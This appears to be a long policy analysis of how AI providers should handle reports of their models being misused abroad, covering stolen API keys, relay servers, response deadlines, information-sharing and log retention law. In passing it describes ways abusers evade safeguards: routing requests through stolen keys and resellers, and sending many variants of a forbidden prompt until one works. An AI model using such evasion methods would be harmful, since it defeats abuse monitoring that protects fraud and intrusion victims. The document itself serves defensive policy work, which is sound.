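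According to the complaint, a user typed a description into a program called de3u, which sent it to a relay server run by the group. The relay used a stolen key to send the request to Microsoft, then returned the image to the user. The relay had a list of addresses for different Azure services, so blocking one key would not necessarily have stopped the program. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. Members then blamed one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and others published the lawyers' personal details. This account comes from Microsoft, the plaintiff, and the reactions it quotes show that the seizure alarmed the group, but not how many users permanently lost access.

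Microsoft's announcement says that the group collected exposed keys from public sources, but the complaint filed the same day says that it is not known precisely how the defendants obtained all of the keys. The difference matters to the keys' owners because a company that left its key in public code can remove it, while one whose internal systems were hacked has a much bigger problem. About five months passed between the discovery and the lawsuit, and the announcement does not say when Microsoft disabled the keys or told their owners.

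The owner of a stolen key needs a replacement, and needs to know which key the thief used and when the misuse began. If the provider knows where the key leaked, it should tell the owner. Unless the leak is closed, the thief can steal the new key the same way, just as an infected camera can be infected again if it is restarted without a new password.

The Delft results suggest that an email alone will often not be enough. Blocking the key gets the owner's attention because it stops the owner's program, but it could harm a hospital that uses the model to sort urgent messages. A milder quarantine would restrict the key to the owner's usual network addresses but leave open the page for creating a new key, so the owner could restore full service without waiting for staff. After repeated leaks, the provider could require the owner to talk to staff first, much as the internet provider stopped letting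 customers release themselves if they kept returning to quarantine.

The owner may also face a bill for the thief's requests. Microsoft's customer agreement, as the complaint quotes it, makes the customer responsible for "any use" that breaks the agreement, which is broad enough to cover use by a thief. Drafters should exempt owners who act promptly on a warning from charges for later misuse, because otherwise the provider earns money for every day it fails to stop the thief.

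### Watching instead of cutting off

Sometimes a provider learns more by leaving an account open. The ring's next requests may reveal its other accounts, the name of another bank or the identity of its leader. If the provider closes one account immediately, the ring learns that it has been found and may abandon the rest before anyone can link them. In Operation Endgame, the authorities planned together and then acted within a single week. Microsoft monitored the Storm-2139 group's communication channels and withheld the identities of two Americans to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

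People continue to lose money while the provider watches. Suppose the ring sends 2,000 messages a day and one recipient in 1,000 loses €3,000. Over five days of watching, victims lose €30,000. If watching reveals three similar accounts that would otherwise have run for another ten days, closing them prevents losses of €180,000, so the delay is worthwhile on balance. But the ten people defrauded during those five days did not agree to it, and the provider can't be sure that it will find any other accounts.

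As with suspending a doubtful account, the harm from delaying a ban depends on how quickly the ring returns. If an immediate ban stops it for only one day, waiting five days adds €6,000 to the losses during that period, not €30,000. A provider could use this argument as an excuse for doing nothing, so one that relies on it should have evidence from earlier bans that abusers return that fast.

A provider shouldn't let an abuser continue so it can learn more about him if, for example, he is producing sexual images of children or planning to attack someone. Where the harm is financial, the provider can limit the losses while it watches by quietly blocking the most dangerous answers, as a sinkhole does, or by giving the bank the wording of new messages so that the bank can warn its customers.

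A senior person should approve the delay, record the reason and set an end date. That person should be independent of the investigators, who have a professional interest in seeing what happens next, and of the staff who manage a large reseller's account. Police may ask for more time, but a request without an order does not oblige the provider to keep serving the ring. Whoever makes the request should say how they will protect the victims.

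The Delft researchers faced a similar choice because they needed a group of customers who received no warning. For ethical reasons, they and the internet provider limited the delay to 14 days. A few days would be a more sensible limit for an active fraud, since its victims could lose much more than the owner of an infected camera.

### Where a banned user goes next

The complaint alleges that two of the Storm-2139 defendants had relay software that reached several other companies' AI services as well as Microsoft's, and that a third had a version for Google's cloud with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Such a group can move to another model by changing a setting. The person who attacked the Mexican public bodies also used more than one provider's models, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If one provider bans a user and the others don't know, the ban may improve that provider's figures without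 reducing the harm abroad.

A ban can still delay the abuser and cost them money, particularly if the other models are less capable or the provider also acts against the account suppliers. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes action in 2023 against Storm-1152, a Vietnamese business that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale to criminals. Microsoft says that seizing Storm-1152's infrastructure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 per cent. It doesn't say how long the reduction lasted or whether the buyers turned to accounts at other companies, so the figure is an upper limit on the action's effect across the internet.

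Repeated action probably works better than one large strike. Microsoft seized about 2,300 domains of the password-stealing service Lumma in May 2025 and has since used an automated programme to try to keep the network from being rebuilt. The head of the German federal police's cybercrime department told reporters that criminals who rebuild leave new leads. For an AI provider, this means continuing to search for a banned ring's wording, tools and payment details, and reviewing any new account that matches.

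### What providers need in order to share

Botnet defenders learned early that no single organisation sees enough of the abuse. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a comparison of 25 widely used blacklists in which more than 99 per cent of the entries appeared on only one list. The low overlap is partly expected, because some of the lists tracked different kinds of abuse. But in another study, even 15 public malware lists combined caught less than 20 per cent of the sites they were meant to detect.

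AI providers already exchange some information. In the password-theft case, OpenAI shared "relevant indicators with industry partners", which it did not name. Information from OpenAI also led Anthropic to the account that was producing fake grassroots posts for Kenya. Anthropic told other AI companies about the covert platform that resold its models to scientists. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of advanced models. An ordinary bank fraud may be too small to report through such a channel, and a provider outside the forum would not hear of it.

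An indicator is useful only if it means the same thing to both companies. Any provider can search for the address of a relay server, a distinctive piece of the ring's instructions or an email address, but an account number from one provider is useless to another. Each entry should include the date of the abuse and the reason for suspicion, because a rented server may have an innocent user a month later. If the ring used a stolen key and the first provider shares the account holder's details instead of the thief's, several AI companies may ban the victim of the theft.

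What the law permits depends on the country and the kind of abuse. The EU's data protection law accepts fraud prevention and network security as legitimate reasons to process personal data, but only as far as strictly necessary. The American Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorised companies to share signs of cyber threats if they first removed personal information they knew was not directly related to the threat. Congress set the act to expire in September 2025, so a company relying on it has to check that an extension is in force. The act covers threats to computers and data, which would include fake bank websites that steal passwords but probably not a romance scam in which the victim simply sends money.

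Companies can often compare records without exchanging readable names. Each converts its banned users' email addresses into *hashes*, fixed strings of characters that are hard to turn back into the addresses, and the other company looks for matches. This gives limited protection, because anyone with the list can hash a particular address and check whether it is there. Hashing protects phone numbers even less, because a computer can try all of them.

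The Rendon Group's recommendations from the Conficker case address much of this. The group recommended a trusted neutral body to hold the collected data, early agreement on who may use it and how, and a way to monitor whether members keep to the agreement. For AI providers, the rules should also require a company to check its own logs before it bans anyone because of another company's report. If the company that shared an indicator later reverses its own ban, it should tell everyone who received the indicator.

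## How fast a provider should act

Suppose the bank's notice reaches the provider in B at 6 p.m. on a Friday. If the provider's staff work office hours, nobody will read it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, and the ring can send messages all weekend. A law that only required the provider to act quickly would leave the two sides to argue afterwards about whether the weekend counted.

The provider has four tasks, and they need separate time limits because they take different amounts of work. Software can acknowledge a notice within seconds. Containing the abuse, for instance by restricting an API key, takes longer because the provider must first find the account and read some of its requests. A report to an authority needs at least a rough description of what happened. The provider can tell the notifier the outcome only after it has made a decision. If a law sets a single time limit for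 a "response", an automatic reply may satisfy it.

### Deadlines for removing content

The closest legal models for containment are the deadlines that apply to websites and social networks. The shortest is in the European Union's regulation on terrorist content, which gives hosts one hour to remove such material after receiving a removal order from a national authority. The order must state why the material is terrorist content, give its exact web address and show that it comes from the authority. An authority that has never sent the host an order must explain the procedure at least 12 hours beforehand, except in an emergency. If the order contains obvious errors or too little information, the host asks for clarification, and the hour starts when the answer arrives.

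If the host has its main establishment in another member state, the authority there can check within 72 hours whether the order seriously or manifestly violates the regulation or fundamental rights. If the order does, the host must restore the material immediately.

The one-hour deadline therefore covers only carrying out a decision that an authority has already made. A provider that receives the bank's notice has to make the decision itself. The regulation also applies only to hosts that make users' information available to the public, which a model API does not do. Albus's *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed* describes the regulation as paving the way for the DSA. But the DSA, which deals with notices from private people, requires hosts to act "expeditiously" and sets no deadline in hours.

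U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives platforms 48 hours from a victim's valid request to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including realistic AI fakes. The request must contain a signature, enough information to find the image, a good-faith statement that the subject did not consent, and contact details. According to the FTC, which has enforced this part of the act since 19 May 2026, a platform can face a penalty of $53,088 per violation. The act is aimed at services that carry users' content, so a company that only sells access to an image model through an API would probably fall outside it.

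India shortened its deadlines sharply on 20 February 2026. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) sets out the new deadlines, and a government statement that ThePrint quoted in August confirms the main cuts. The table compares the new deadlines with the European and American limits.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit | Who has judged the content by then |
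|---|---|---|---|
| EU, terrorist content | Removal order | 1 hour | A national authority |
| India, unlawful content | Court order or government notice | 3 hours (previously 36) | A court or the government |
| India, nudity, sexual acts or impersonation | Complaint by or for the person shown | 2 hours (previously 24) | Nobody |
| India, other content concerning an individual | Complaint | 36 hours (previously 72) | Nobody |
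| India, general complaints | Complaint | 7 days (previously 15) | Nobody |
| US, intimate images | Valid request by or for the person shown | 48 hours | Nobody |

India's rules also come closest to a duty of containment for AI services. According to SCC Online (2026), a service that learns of a violation in which synthetic content was created or shared, whether through a complaint or on its own, must act quickly and appropriately, which can include suspending the user's account. The rule sets no deadline in hours. Its definition of synthetic content covers images, sound and video but, as Freshfields points out, not text, so it would cover a cloned voice used to impersonate the bank's manager but not the ring's text messages.

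Few laws set a time limit for acknowledging a complaint. The 2025 text of the Government of India's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* gave companies 24 hours, and neither Freshfields nor SCC Online lists a change to that period. The American act does not require an acknowledgement, but the FTC recommends that platforms give each request an identifying number and tell the person whether they removed the content and, if they didn't, why. The FTC also reminds platforms that the act protects people who have no account with them. The victims of an AI provider's customer usually won't have an account with the provider.

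### Whether misuse abroad is a reportable incident

Several newer laws require AI companies to report incidents to an authority. Most of them would not cover the Mexican intrusion or the bank fraud, because they deal with much larger disasters or with failures of the company's own systems.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with the most computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Harm done with a model counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of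 several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The person who attacked the Mexican public bodies typed more than a thousand prompts, so that attack would probably not count even if the damage had exceeded $1 billion. The definition applies wherever the victims are.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter limit of 72 hours from when a large developer determines that an incident has occurred. Its definition of an incident is similarly narrow, so it would not cover ordinary fraud either.

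The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, sets the fastest reporting schedule. A covered company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. But NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services on the company's own systems. A fraud ring's use of a model it pays for doesn't qualify, because the provider's systems are working as designed. Even the use of stolen keys may not qualify, because in the cases Anthropic describes, the thieves took the keys from customers' systems without breaking into Anthropic's.

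The best candidate is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, signatories must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days depending on its severity, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The limit for the first report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to property. The period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which could happen through a notice from abroad.

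Emptying hundreds of bank accounts may well count as serious harm to property, though the AI Act doesn't say how much money makes harm serious or whether the harm must occur in the EU. The code also requires signatories to give third parties a clear way to report incidents. The bank could use it, but the provider's report would go to EU authorities, which may have no connection with A, B or C.

China's rules for generative AI services come closest to covering misuse itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, they require a provider to report users' misuse to the authorities promptly, but they set no deadline. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a model that a Chinese company sells only abroad.

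| Rule | What starts the clock | First report due | Would the bank fraud count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Awareness of a significant incident in the company's own systems | 24 hours | No |
| SB 53 (California) | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| Code of practice (EU) | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Possibly |
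| Generative AI rules (China) | Discovery of misuse | "Promptly" | Possibly, if the service is offered in China |

Outside the Chinese rules, none of these definitions can be relied on to cover ordinary misuse abroad, so a drafter who wants providers to report it has to write a new one. The new definition could cover any case in which the provider has confirmed the misuse and found at least one identifiable victim in another country. The time limit should not start when the provider "determines" that this has happened, as it does in New York, because the provider could then delay its report by delaying its investigation. Starting the limit when the notice arrives avoids this problem, if the limit allows enough time to investigate.

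### How fast the attackers worked

Some of the attacks in Anthropic's September report took less time than the shortest reporting period. People linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen developer token (a string of characters that gives a program access to a service) to gain full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another member of the same loose group broke into a software company and copied data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. He then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

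A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, adapting one successful method slightly for each. In one of the slower cases, ShinyHunters attackers used one stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack further organisations.

Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they may be faster than most. The two periods also aren't directly comparable, because the three hours passed inside one victim's network, while the three weeks are how long a stolen key remained useful. A victim is unlikely to notice a break-in, learn which model the attacker used, find the provider's address and write a notice within three hours. Only the victim's own defences or the provider's automatic detection could have interrupted the three-hour attack.

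### What one, 24 and 72 hours would prevent

The value of a deadline depends on how long the abuse would otherwise continue. If the abuse would last *D* days, the notice arrives on day *n*, and the provider contains the abuse *r* days later, the provider prevents *D* − *n* − *r* days of abuse, or none if the result is negative. For example, if a thief would use a stolen key for 21 days, the notice arrives on day 7, and the provider takes three days to contain the abuse, the provider prevents 11 days of it.

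The next table applies the formula to Anthropic's four cases, with times in hours. The arrival times are invented, and the calculation assumes the provider uses all the time the rule allows.

| Case | Total length | Notice arrives after | Prevented with a 1-hour limit | With 24 hours | With 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of one victim's cloud systems | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Login tokens from over 40 organisations | 34 | 6 | 27 | 4 | 0 |
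| Attacks on about 30 AI companies | 96 | 12 | 83 | 60 | 12 |
| Use of one stolen key | 504 | 168 | 335 | 312 | 264 |

In a long campaign, a delay of days rather than weeks does little damage. For the stolen key, the 24-hour rule is 93 per cent as effective as the one-hour rule, and even the 72-hour rule is 79 per cent as effective. The limit matters far more for attacks that last only a few days. If the criminal who attacked the AI companies spread his attacks evenly over the four days, the one-hour rule would have spared about 26 of the 30, the 24-hour rule about 19 and the 72-hour rule about four.

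A delay before the notice arrives matters as much as a delay afterwards. If the bank takes two days to find the provider's address, the effect is the same as giving the provider two more days to act. A reporting page that outsiders can find may therefore prevent more abuse than having staff handle notices overnight. Delays also add up along a chain of companies. If the provider has 24 hours to act and only forwards the notice to a reseller that has another 24, *r* is two days.

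The formula assumes that every hour is equally harmful and that the ring does not return through a new account. In a data theft, however, most of the damage may occur in the first few hours. Closing the account afterwards does not bring the data back, though it may protect the next victim.

### What a short deadline does to review

A one-hour limit is most demanding when many notices arrive together. A provider that receives 1,000 notices a day and spends 30 minutes on each needs 21 reviewers on duty at all times, who can finish 42 notices an hour. If 100 victims of one fraud send notices within the same hour, the reviewers have less than 13 minutes for each, and reviewers who hurry suspend more honest customers. With a 24-hour limit, the same reviewers could work through the extra notices at night, when fewer arrive. They would also have time to ask a reseller which of its customers sent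 the requests. A 72-hour limit would let a small provider leave Friday evening's notices until Monday, but a reviewer who starts a difficult case 63 hours after the notice arrived has only nine hours left to finish it.

Website rules suggest how companies act when they lack time. Under the American act, a platform is not liable for removing a lawful image if it acted in good faith and the circumstances made the image look unlawful, but it faces a penalty for leaving an unlawful image online. The law firm Latham & Watkins therefore advises platforms to err on the side of removal unless the content is clearly lawful. That may be reasonable for intimate images, because wrongly removing one usually does less harm than wrongly leaving one online. It is a poor choice for a reseller's key, because honest customers share the same key.

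Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights finds that the way authorities and platforms moderate terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. The agency does not attribute the difference to the one-hour rule alone. But an AI provider with few reviewers who read Arabic would face a similar risk if it had to judge an Arabic-speaking customer's requests within an hour.

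The Indian legal news service LiveLaw (2026) has gone to court over two of its Instagram videos that users in India can no longer see. The videos reported on Supreme Court proceedings. LiveLaw's petition also challenges rules that require automated blocking, and in November the Delhi High Court asked the other side to respond. Whatever the reason for this restriction, a company with two or three hours to act has a strong incentive to automate the decision, and software may not distinguish a court report from the offence it describes.

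A provider can avoid part of this trade-off by containing the harm before it makes a final decision. It can impose a rate limit or another mild measure within a few hours, then take several days to decide whether to close the account. The EU's terrorist content regulation similarly requires a host that removes material on another state's order to be able to restore it. A temporary measure needs an end date, because otherwise a provider could restrict a customer quickly to meet the deadline and never finish the review.

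### What phishing sites show about incentives

The best evidence on response times comes from phishing sites, fake pages that collect people's passwords. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest et al., 2020) traced visits to such sites and found that the average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Defenders detected it about nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took about seven more hours to reach their full effect. In an attack that matched these averages, the warnings would be fully effective for only the last five hours. If they had reached full effect within one hour of detection, that would have been 11 hours. A few hours' delay therefore matters in phishing, and the bank in C is dealing with a form of it.

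Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton asked in 2008 why hosts remove some kinds of site much sooner than others. Phishing sites disappeared after about four hours on average when the bank, or the company it paid to remove them, knew about them. Similar sites that the responsible company had missed lasted about five days, often because competitors that knew about them did not share their lists. Sites that recruited "money mules", people who pass on stolen money through their own accounts, lasted almost two weeks on average. These sites hurt the banks as a group but did not imitate any particular bank, so no bank took responsibility for removing them.

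Websites with images of child sexual abuse lasted longest of the three, about a month on average, although such images are illegal almost everywhere. The British hotline that supplied the data reported sites hosted abroad to hotlines or police in the host's country, who had other work to do, rather than to the hosts themselves. Moore and Clayton concluded that the incentives of whoever asked for removal mattered more than the penalties available. But the kinds of site also differed in other ways, such as how they were hosted, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of incentives. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the phishing sites that the responsible company knew about with those it had missed, because those sites were otherwise alike.

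A legal deadline matters most to those who can't keep pressing an AI provider to act, such as a pensioner in C who has lost her savings or an agency that handles thousands of cases, because it requires the provider to act without reminders. A large bank needs the deadline less because it can pay someone to telephone the provider every hour. Drafters should also allow a national cyber agency or a charity to follow up notices for people who can't do so themselves.

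Publishing response times would give providers another incentive to act quickly. An average alone would be misleading, because most phishing sites disappear quickly while a few survive for weeks. A provider should publish the median and the time within which it dealt with 90 per cent of notices. It should also give separate figures for notices from abroad, so that readers can see whether foreign victims wait longer than domestic ones.

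### Deadlines by severity

A single time limit for all notices would be too slow for an intrusion in progress or stricter than necessary for a fraud that ended last month. The code of practice and India's rules both set different limits for different types of harm, and a duty for AI providers could do the same. The limits below are a proposal based on the attack speeds above. The containment limit starts when the provider has something that its staff can look up.

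| | Acknowledgement | First containment | Outcome to the notifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion in progress, or other abuse likely to cause grave harm within a day | Immediately, with a case number | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Other abuse that is still continuing, such as the bank fraud | Immediately, with a case number | 24 hours | 7 days |
| Abuse that appears to have ended | Immediately, with a case number | 7 days | 14 days |
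| Nothing that staff can look up | Immediately, with a case number | None yet | 7 days, saying what is missing |

A four-hour limit keeps most of the benefit of a one-hour limit. It would prevent 24 hours of abuse instead of 27 in the 34-hour case, and 80 hours instead of 83 in the attacks on AI companies. The three-hour attack would in practice be over before the provider acted under either limit. A reviewer could use the three extra hours to read the surrounding requests and call a colleague who knows the language.

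For the bank fraud, a 24-hour limit is a compromise between victims' losses and the provider's staffing. In the earlier invented example, the ring stole a total of €6,000 from two new victims each day, so extending the limit to 72 hours would let it steal another €12,000 from four more people. Shortening the limit to one hour would save at most €5,750, and the provider would need enough night staff to review every such notice.

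Because notifiers have a reason to overstate a case's urgency and providers have a reason to understate it, the severity tier should depend on facts that both can check, such as whether the account has sent similar requests in the past day and whether the attacker has access to somebody's systems. If the provider assigns a lower tier than the notifier asked for, it should say so in its acknowledgement, so that the notifier can object while the abuse is still going on.

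Some cases change tier. An apparently completed theft may turn out to be the first step in an attack on the victim's customers, as happened at the software company. The provider should then apply the shorter limit as soon as it learns this, without waiting for a second notice.

### Round-the-clock staff

The four-hour limit requires someone to be available at night and at weekends. This matters especially for foreign harm, because six on Friday evening in B may be Saturday morning in C, when the bank's customers are reading their messages. Some AI companies already have such arrangements. In answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI described on-call rotations, and the Chinese company Z.ai said it had a 24-hour duty roster and could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. Both companies were describing their plans for AI safety incidents in general, so it is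 unclear whether an email from a foreign bank would reach the staff on call.

Staffing a desk around the clock is expensive for a small provider. A week has 168 hours, so one desk takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A company that gets ten notices a day would employ them for five hours of reviewing a day. Exempting small companies would be cheaper, but fraud rings would soon learn which companies were exempt. It would be better to let small providers share a desk or keep one person on call whom the software alerts only for notices in the most urgent tier. That person needs authority to restrict a key without first reaching a manager.

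### Fixed limits or "without undue delay"

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets the deadlines in days. The vague phrase has advantages. It allows more time when a notice is in a rare language, when malicious complaints flood in, or when a customer needs until morning to explain. It also requires a provider to act in ten minutes if the case is simple, whereas a provider with a fixed limit of 24 hours may think it acceptable to wait until hour 23.

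A vague standard for how fast a provider must act is of little use to a foreign victim. She would have to prove in another country's court how long a diligent provider would have taken, using records that only the provider has. With a fixed time limit, she can compare the date of the notice with the date the provider acted. Regulators and researchers can do the same for thousands of notices. This comparison isn't possible for any of the published cases today.

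Both the one-hour rule and the American act require removal as soon as possible and in any case within a fixed limit. A duty for AI providers should do the same. Like the EU regulation, it should let a provider exceed the limit for reasons outside its control. The provider should have to tell the notifier before the deadline what is causing the delay and when it expects to finish. To prevent abuse of this exception, a provider that lacks information should have to request all of it in one message and meanwhile act on whatever it can already check.

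The suspended customer needs a deadline too, because an honest business loses money every hour it is suspended. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports that in December 2026 India's technology ministry advised platforms to share government takedown notices with affected users and to explain the action and the alleged violation. An AI provider that restricts a reseller's key should normally give its reasons when it does so. If that would help the ring hide evidence, the provider can wait a fixed number of days before explaining.

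## What to log and how long to keep it

A provider may open the bank's notice within minutes and still find nothing, because it deleted the ring's requests weeks earlier. Whether the evidence survives depends on two practices, *retention* and *preservation*. Retention means keeping every customer's records for a fixed period and then deleting them. Preservation starts later and exempts only specified data from that deletion.

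### What each record proves

An investigator has to show what someone did with the model and who that person was, and no single record proves both. The table includes *tool calls*, the instructions a model sends to run a command, search the web or use another program.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who registered and whose card paid | Whether that person sent the requests; the card or key may be stolen |
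| Network address and time | Which internet connection sent a request | Who was at the machine; the address may be the reseller's server |
| Request number and key | That a log found elsewhere matches a request at this provider | Who was using the key |
| Requests and answers | What the user wanted, and whether the model helped or refused | Whether anyone received the message or lost money |
| Tool calls | Which commands the model issued | What happened on machines the provider cannot see |
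| Safety flags | What the provider's software noticed, and when | Whether the flagged text was criminal; whether anyone read the alert |
| Reseller's customer identifier | Which of the reseller's customers sent the request | That customer's name, unless the reseller supplies it |

The provider should log the time to the second and the port number with each network address. Mobile operators often let many customers share one address at the same moment, and the port number distinguishes their connections. Without these details, the internet company in A may be unable to identify which customer sent the request.

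The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* offers a rough minimum list of what to log. It allows authorities with a subpoena to obtain a customer's name, address, session times, temporarily assigned network addresses and means of payment. But it covers only information the provider has, and does not require anyone to record it.

Tool calls matter most in intrusions, where the attack consists of the commands sent through them. Some tools run on the customer's own computer, so the provider sees the command and only as much of the result as the customer's program sends back. Others run on the provider's servers and leave more data there. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, data from the company's code execution tool can remain on its servers for up to 30 days.

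Safety flags can embarrass the provider. If its software flagged an account on 3 March and staff closed it on 20 April, the record shows that the provider had a reason to look 48 days earlier. A duty to keep records should therefore explicitly include flags. It should also cover when each notice arrived, which searches staff ran in response and when they restricted the key. These records contain little of what customers wrote, so privacy is a weak reason for deleting them after a month.

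### Seeing past the reseller

In the bank case, the provider's account records identify only the reseller. Some providers now let customers attach a label for the person behind each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require a safety identifier, which is a hashed username or email address that stays the same for each end user. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* describes a version for resale, in which the reseller registers each company it supplies and can add the company's country, a hash of its email address and the date it became a customer. These details are all optional, and *User Profiles* states that Anthropic does not verify them.

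If a reseller sends an identifier for each user, the provider can block the ring without blocking the reseller's other users. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns its customers that requests without identifiers share a single identity, so one abusive user can get the whole account blocked. Honest resellers therefore have a commercial reason to send identifiers. A reseller that depends on the ring for its income can invent a new identifier for each request, but the provider should be suspicious if none of the reseller's users ever seem to return.

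### What the main providers keep

The table covers requests and answers sent through each company's API. It draws on the companies' own terms.

| Service | Ordinary content | Flagged content | Terms with less or no storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to protect others from harm | Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring, on approval |
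| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Zero data retention, but normally not for Fable and Mythos models |
| Google's Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period | None given |
| Google Cloud, standard models | Not logged for abuse monitoring | Prompts up to 90 days | Exempt by default under a master agreement; others can apply |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" | Up to 30 days | No separate period | May be unavailable |
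| Microsoft Foundry | Not logged for abuse monitoring | A sample, for human review; no period given | Modified abuse monitoring, on approval |

A Microsoft employee wrote on a support forum that the company's Azure OpenAI service retains data for up to 30 days (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

Most of these periods are maximums. They began as privacy promises to customers, so a provider that deleted the text after a week would break none of them. For API data, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises deletion within 30 days, while the API documentation states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for models where retention is compulsory. Both can be true if most content is deleted well before day 30. A victim needs a minimum period, which someone would have to write into a law or contract.

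What a provider logs matters, as does how long it keeps the logs. Google Cloud stores suspicious prompts to its standard models but does not mention storing the answers. The bank has the text of a message the model wrote, which a search of stored prompts may not find. Microsoft's reviewers retrieve individual items by request number, so a notifier has another reason to include one if it can.

Some content lasts much longer than 30 days because the customer chose to save it. OpenAI generally keeps uploaded files and stored conversations until the customer deletes them, and Anthropic does the same with files and agent sessions. A provider should copy these items before it warns or questions a customer, because the customer can delete them.

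### Contracts under which the provider stores nothing

Anthropic's zero data retention arrangement has exceptions. Anthropic can keep content for up to two years if its safety software flags it, regardless of the contract. The arrangement also doesn't cover features that need storage, such as file uploads and code execution, so investigators may find records of a ring that used them.

OpenAI's version leaves less, because its staff receive only alerts, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. If the company needs to investigate severe risks, it can withdraw the arrangement for particular models, then keep and read flagged content. But it promises the customer advance written notice, and a reseller that cooperates with the ring would pass the warning on. The withdrawal also affects only later requests.

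Choosing a storage region can have the same effect as asking for no storage. OpenAI customers who choose to store data in countries such as Australia, India or Singapore need approval for Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring, both of which keep most of their content out of the abuse logs. Account and billing data are handled separately and may stay elsewhere. If a criminal ring buys access from a reseller with a project set up this way, it may leave payment records without any record of the text.

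OpenAI has also been developing an option in which it stores the content but the customer holds the encryption keys. An order to OpenAI could secure that data, but investigators would still need the customer's key to read it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that zero data retention has never applied to ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions. It is therefore mainly a problem when the abuser uses a business account.

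Since 9 June 2026, 30-day retention has been compulsory for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this by pointing to attacks that are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. The same reasoning applies to the bank fraud. One message in a bank's style could be the bank's own work, but 2,000 a day with links to a fake website could not. However, the rule covers only Anthropic's strongest models, and a fraud ring can write convincing text messages with a much weaker one.

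### How preservation works

The main treaty on the subject is the Budapest Convention of 2001, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). If B and C have both joined it, preservation in the bank case can go as follows.

1. The bank sends its notice, and the provider copies the matching records to a separate store. It needs no order for this, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms let them keep data longer to deal with abuse.
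2. Police in C ask B to secure the data, through a contact point that B must staff day and night. They name the offence, the data they want and its connection with the offence, explain the urgency and pass on what they know about who holds it.
3. B's authorities have the provider preserve the data under B's own law. They can refuse if they consider the offence political or the request a threat to B's sovereignty or security. In general they cannot refuse because the conduct is legal in B, though the treaty lets states reserve that right for some offences.
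4. C has at least 60 days to send a formal request for mutual legal assistance.
5. Once B receives that request, the data stay preserved until B decides on it.

Under the convention, if B finds that a service provider in another state helped to transmit the communication, B must also quickly give C enough traffic data to identify that provider. In the bank case, C could use this data to identify a reseller abroad long before anyone hands over a message.

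If B is the United States, step 3 is a preservation request. An American authority can make one without a judge, but police in C can't make one themselves, so they have to find an American authority willing to do it for them. The provider must then keep the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the authority renews the request. Cyber Policy Portal's text of the newer United Nations cybercrime convention also limits domestic preservation orders to 90 days, renewable.

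EU member states have had a faster procedure since 18 August 2026. EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings* explains that a judge or, for some data, a prosecutor can send a European Preservation Order directly to a provider's office or representative in another member state. The provider must act immediately and keep the data for 60 days, and the authority can extend this by 30 days. Preservation ends after that unless the authority has already requested the data, for example through mutual legal assistance. Providers that fail to comply can be fined up to 2 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

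It is uncertain whether the order applies to a model API. The law firm Baker McKenzie warns that companies may struggle to tell whether the rules cover a service. The regulation covers services that process users' data only if storage is a defining part of what the customer gets. An API that holds customers' files fits that description better than one that only answers requests.

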